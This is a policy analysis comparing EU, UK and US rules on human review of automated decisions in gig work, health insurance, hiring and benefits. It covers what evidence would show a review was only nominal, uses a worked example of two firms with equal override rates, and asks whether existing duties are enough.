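Researchers can tell careful reviewers from careless ones because they know which recommendations were wrong. An inspector or a court usually has to work from whatever records the organisation kept. The laws differ in which records an organisation must keep, who can demand to see them and what happens if it can't produce any.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives reviewers the clearest protection. It covers app-based work for companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Under Article 10 of the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the staff who oversee the software must have the authority to override it.

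Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that only four member states wrote the directive into national law by the 2 December 2026 deadline. A directive generally binds companies only through national law, so most drivers and couriers can't yet rely on it against a platform.

| Law | Who owes the duty | How it defines authority | Records | Who can enforce | Maximum penalty | Individual's remedy | Enforcement so far |
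|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Controller | Guidelines: authority and competence to change the decision | Evidence of compliance; guidelines ask for a record of human involvement | Data protection authorities; individuals in court | €20m or 4% of turnover | Complaint or lawsuit; explanation if solely automated | Uber: €825m fine under appeal; court-ordered disclosure |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Able to override; "necessary" authority and support | System logs for six months; provider's technical documents for ten years | Market surveillance authorities; consumer groups | €15m or 3% of turnover | Explanation and complaint | None; duties start in December 2027 |
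| Platform Work Directive | Digital labour platforms | Authority to override automated decisions | Evaluation every two years; written reasons for serious decisions | National authorities; workers and their representatives | Same ceiling as the GDPR | Explanation, review, correction or compensation | Too new |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Health plan | Qualified professional must review refusals | Published coverage criteria and refusal figures | CMS | Fines based mostly on members affected; suspended enrolment | Appeal, including outside review | Audit findings, but no reported fine for wrongly refusing medical care |
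| California SB 1120 | Health plan or insurer | Only a competent clinician may refuse | Written policies; reasons for refusal | Two state regulators | No amount set; wilful breach by a plan is a crime | Independent medical review | None public under its software rules |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Controller | "Meaningful" involvement; draft guidance adds authority to alter the decision | Draft guidance: how the human took part | ICO; individuals in court | £17.5m or 4% of turnover | Explanation and human intervention if solely automated | Findings on recruiters, no reported fine |
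| California privacy regulations | Business | Authority to change the decision based on own analysis | Definition of human involvement requires none | Privacy agency; attorney general | $2,663 per violation, $7,988 if intentional | Opt-out or appeal; explanation | Starts January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Employer | None required, but an adverse finding blocks use of the output | Written notice to the employee | Labor Commissioner; public prosecutors | $500 per violation, plus possible punitive damages | Notice and complaint | Starts July 2027 |

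### Who suffers when the evidence is missing

Under the GDPR, the UK articles and California's privacy regulations, people may have to show that a review was nominal before they can get an explanation. The directive avoids this problem because it covers decisions "taken or supported by" software, whatever a human did afterwards.

A platform that suspends a courier must give him written reasons by the time the suspension takes effect. If he asks for a review, it has two weeks to send a reply that is "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". If the platform replies only that a team looked again, it would arguably breach that rule, and he could show this from the letter alone. His representatives can also act for several couriers together. If 200 of them received the same three sentences, the letters would be evidence that nobody had considered their cases individually.

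The laws also differ on who loses when nobody can establish what a reviewer did. The Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) uses software to select taxpayers. Its published response to the Dutch Data Protection Authority lists the authority's concerns, including that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet demonstrate it. The authority therefore objected to missing proof as well as missing intervention. The immediate consequence was mild, though, as the authority urgently asked for a plan, by 1 December 2025, to test the selection tools.

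The ICO found that British employers also could not consistently show how they kept hiring managers from relying too heavily on scores when many people applied. SB 947 would shift the burden of proof to such an employer, which Article 26 of the AI Act does not clearly do. A Medicare plan also bears the burden in a fast appeal, but only on whether the patient needs care.

The size of the penalty matters less than the chance of incurring it. Suppose a proper review of a dismissal takes a manager an hour and costs the employer $60. Ignoring punitive damages, a $500 penalty makes skipping the review more expensive on average only if the employer has more than a 12 per cent chance of having to pay it. The chance may well be lower, because only public officials can bring cases under SB 947.

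### What an inspector could use as proof

Review times are often the easiest evidence to get. A refusal approved in two seconds proves that nobody read a 40-page file, but the reviewer may have been away from the desk while a file stayed open for 20 minutes. The AP, the Dutch authority, warns that no single length of time is right for every decision, so an inspector would need to compare the times with the length and difficulty of the files. The EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during oversight work, and an inspector could compare such a limit with the actual rota.

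Access logs record which documents the reviewer opened. If a refusal letter discusses a patient's clinical notes but nobody opened them, the reasons must have come from elsewhere, perhaps a summary or the software itself. Written reasons are stronger evidence of a real review when they mention a relevant fact that the software did not use. Hundreds of identical paragraphs suggest a nominal review, although identical cases can deserve identical reasons.

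Even a complete log of overrides may omit the information the reviewer had when she made her decision. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) gives the example of a clinician who overrides a model's confident recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be able to prove the override, but not which version of the model she used, what confidence score it displayed or what other information she had. Another participant in the discussion, Royce Priem, points out that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision. If the system doesn't record them then, an inspector can't reconstruct them.

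Inspectors can also ask reviewers to demonstrate an override. In one of the AP's examples, a manager receives an alert that an employee is underperforming and immediately sees that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has told him how to change the record. A five-minute demonstration at his desk would reveal this problem, which an inspector would not find by reading his job description.

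When two people review the same case, the EDPS wants institutions to record how often they disagree. If a pair agreed on every one of 5,000 difficult cases, an inspector should ask whether one reviewer could see the other's answer.

None of these records measures how many wrong recommendations reviewers approve. To measure that, an inspector needs to know the right answers. One way to get them is a blind re-review, in which an expert decides a sample of old cases without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The alternative is to give reviewers test cases with known errors. The AP calls this "mystery shopping" in its draft guidelines, which it had issued by the end of July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The AP also suggests mixing randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm selected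 for checks, so that reviewers can't assume everyone they see is suspect.

A re-review needs only old files, which a regulator can often demand. Planting errors means feeding false cases into the organisation's process, so it is much harder without the organisation's help.

### Two firms with the same override rate

Suppose two firms each receive 10,000 recommendations to refuse an application, and the reviewers at each overturn 50 of them.

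| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 800 | 60 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers caught | 40 (5%) | 48 (80%) |
| Correct recommendations that reviewers overturned | 10 | 2 |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| People wrongly refused | 760 | 12 |

The firms have the same override rate, although firm A wrongly refused more than 60 times as many people. To tell them apart, an inspector also needs an estimate of how often the software is wrong.

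She could estimate the error rate by drawing 400 of firm A's cases at random for blind re-review. On average, 32 of the 400 recommendations, or 8 per cent, would be found wrong. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 400), or about 2.7 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 5.3 and 10.7 per cent.

That estimate is precise enough to show that firm A's reviewers missed most of the software's errors. Even at an error rate of 5.3 per cent, the software made 530 wrong recommendations. The reviewers overturned only 50 recommendations in total, so they caught at most 50 of the 530, or about 9 per cent. The inspector can draw this conclusion without checking whether any override was right.

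A sample of the same size from firm B would contain only two or three wrong recommendations on average, and about one sample in eleven would contain none. If the inspector found two, the total number of errors among the 10,000 cases could plausibly be anywhere from about six to 180. Firm B's 50 overrides might then have caught nearly every error or little more than a quarter of them. Measuring its error rate to within 0.3 percentage points would take a sample of about 2,500 cases.

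The expert's mistakes also matter more at firm B. If she wrongly disagrees with the software in 2 per cent of cases, she counts about eight correct decisions as errors, on top of the two or three real ones. A second expert would have to check every disagreement.

Test cases work better when real errors are rare. If the inspector planted 50 known errors at each firm, firm A's reviewers would catch two or three and firm B's about 40. The margin of error for firm B would be about 11 percentage points, far smaller than the gap between the firms. But the result depends on which errors are planted. An income with an extra zero is easier to spot than a decision that applies a rule changed last month, so the inspector should copy mistakes found in earlier appeals.

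These methods suit benefit claims and many insurance refusals better than hiring, where there is often no agreed right answer.

### Targets and penalties for disagreeing

A reviewer who notices an error may let it stand if correcting it could harm her. According to the AP, the handbook for Poland's job centre system stated that the system recorded every change staff made. During the pilot, a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. This helps explain why staff so rarely overrode the system.

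Article 10(2) of the Platform Work Directive protects overseers from dismissal, "disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for exercising their functions. A platform that cut a reviewer's bonus because she had restored too many accounts would probably breach it. A target for how often reviewers agree with the software is harder to challenge under this rule until a manager penalises somebody for missing it. Even before then, an inspector could argue that the target deprives reviewers of the authority that the same article requires.

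The protection's scope is also unclear. It covers people whom the platform charges with "oversight and evaluation", but the employee who decides on a suspension and the contact person who explains it to the driver may not be among them. Article 11 requires contact persons to have authority but does not repeat the protection. The sensible reading is that anyone whose job is to override automated decisions is an overseer, but a platform might dispute this.

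SB 947 is the only other law in the table that expressly bans punishing reviewers, but its ban on retaliation is much narrower. Under the other six, a reviewer or regulator has to rely on more general wording.

The argument is probably strongest under the AI Act, because a pay scheme that penalizes reviewers for overrides could breach the deployer's duty to give them authority and support. A regulator would need to show only that the scheme existed and that managers applied it.

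Under the GDPR, a regulator would argue that a reviewer who fears punishment has no "actual influence" on the result. The AEPD's warning against capping or punishing overrides supports this. The EDPS recommends that operators be able to act "without fear of repercussions", according to Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025). Its later checklist also calls for a formal way to halt a whole system without risk of reprisal. All of this is guidance. A court that accepted it would conclude that the decisions were solely automated and ask whether an exception applied, but it would not necessarily ban penalties for reviewers.

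In the UK, an employer in that position could usually keep its penalties and provide the safeguards for automated decisions instead. The ICO once said that reviewers must feel confident they will not be penalised for an override, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO's 2026 draft criteria require discretion and authority but don't mention penalties, though the ICO says the list is not exhaustive. California's privacy regulations support a similar argument, since a reviewer who must meet a quota can hardly change decisions "based on her analysis". Again, the business could respond by offering notice, explanation and an opt-out or appeal.

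The health insurance rules provide the weakest basis for proving and punishing a nominal review. A California regulator could argue that a strict target, like the one naviHealth reportedly set, lets software "supplant" the clinician's decision in breach of SB 1120. Under the Medicare rules, CMS would have to show that the target led the plan to ignore the patient's own circumstances. Neither law bans such a target, but it would be useful evidence under both.

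Employers need some way to deal with careless reviewers. The AP thinks that assessors should not be punished for a mistake, but that organisations must still be able to assess the quality of their work. It adds that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question an algorithm. If firm A's managers checked only overrides, they would find ten mistakes among the 50 overrides and none of the 760 errors that reviewers let through, so only reviewers who disagreed with the software could get a bad mark. A fair check would also sample cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software, and would compare each decision with an independent answer. An inspector can find out which method a firm uses by reading its instructions for quality checks.

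### Whether the existing duties are enough

Those who think the duties are already enforceable can point out that ordinary business records, such as caseloads, bonus schemes and access logs, can show that a review was nominal without proof of what the reviewer was thinking. Where the organisation must justify itself, as Uber had to before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, it can lose the case if it describes its process only vaguely. Courts can also derive specific duties from general wording. The AP cites an Austrian ruling that a controller must train and instruct evaluators so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

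A regulator can apply general words such as "authority" or "support" to an override form or bonus scheme that no legislator thought of, while an organisation can keep every record on a fixed list and still conduct poor reviews. Logging every document reviewers open and every minute they spend is also a form of staff surveillance.

The first argument for further duties is that there has been little enforcement. Even Uber's fine was for missing reviews, not nominal ones. Organisations are also unsure what counts as proof. Participants in an ICO roundtable said that a key challenge was demonstrating that human involvement was more than a token, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence of inconsistent implementation. This also harms firms with good reviewers, such as firm B, which would struggle to prove from its override rate that it was any better than firm A.

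The law could make some nominal reviews easier to prove by requiring organisations to store, for each decision, the software's recommendation, the information the reviewer saw, the documents she opened and her decision. These records would catch someone who approves files without opening them. But reviewers who open every file for three minutes and then defer to the software could leave the same logs as reviewers who assess each case themselves.

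Only a test would distinguish those two firms, so requiring tests would help more than requiring more records. The directive comes closest to requiring them. Every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, involve the workers' representatives and share the results with them. But the directive does not expressly require platforms to measure how many wrong recommendations their reviewers catch. The EDPS checklist includes such tests, but it is voluntary.

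Green proposes that agencies prove people can oversee an algorithm before using it. A narrower testing duty could let an organisation start using the algorithm, then require it to report the results of regular tests to the regulator. The organisation would have a motive to plant easy errors in the tests, so the regulator or an independent auditor should choose them. Small employers might still find this too expensive, and for hiring decisions someone would first have to define what counts as an error. But for a firm like A or B, 50 test cases among 10,000 would add only half a per cent to the reviewers' caseload.
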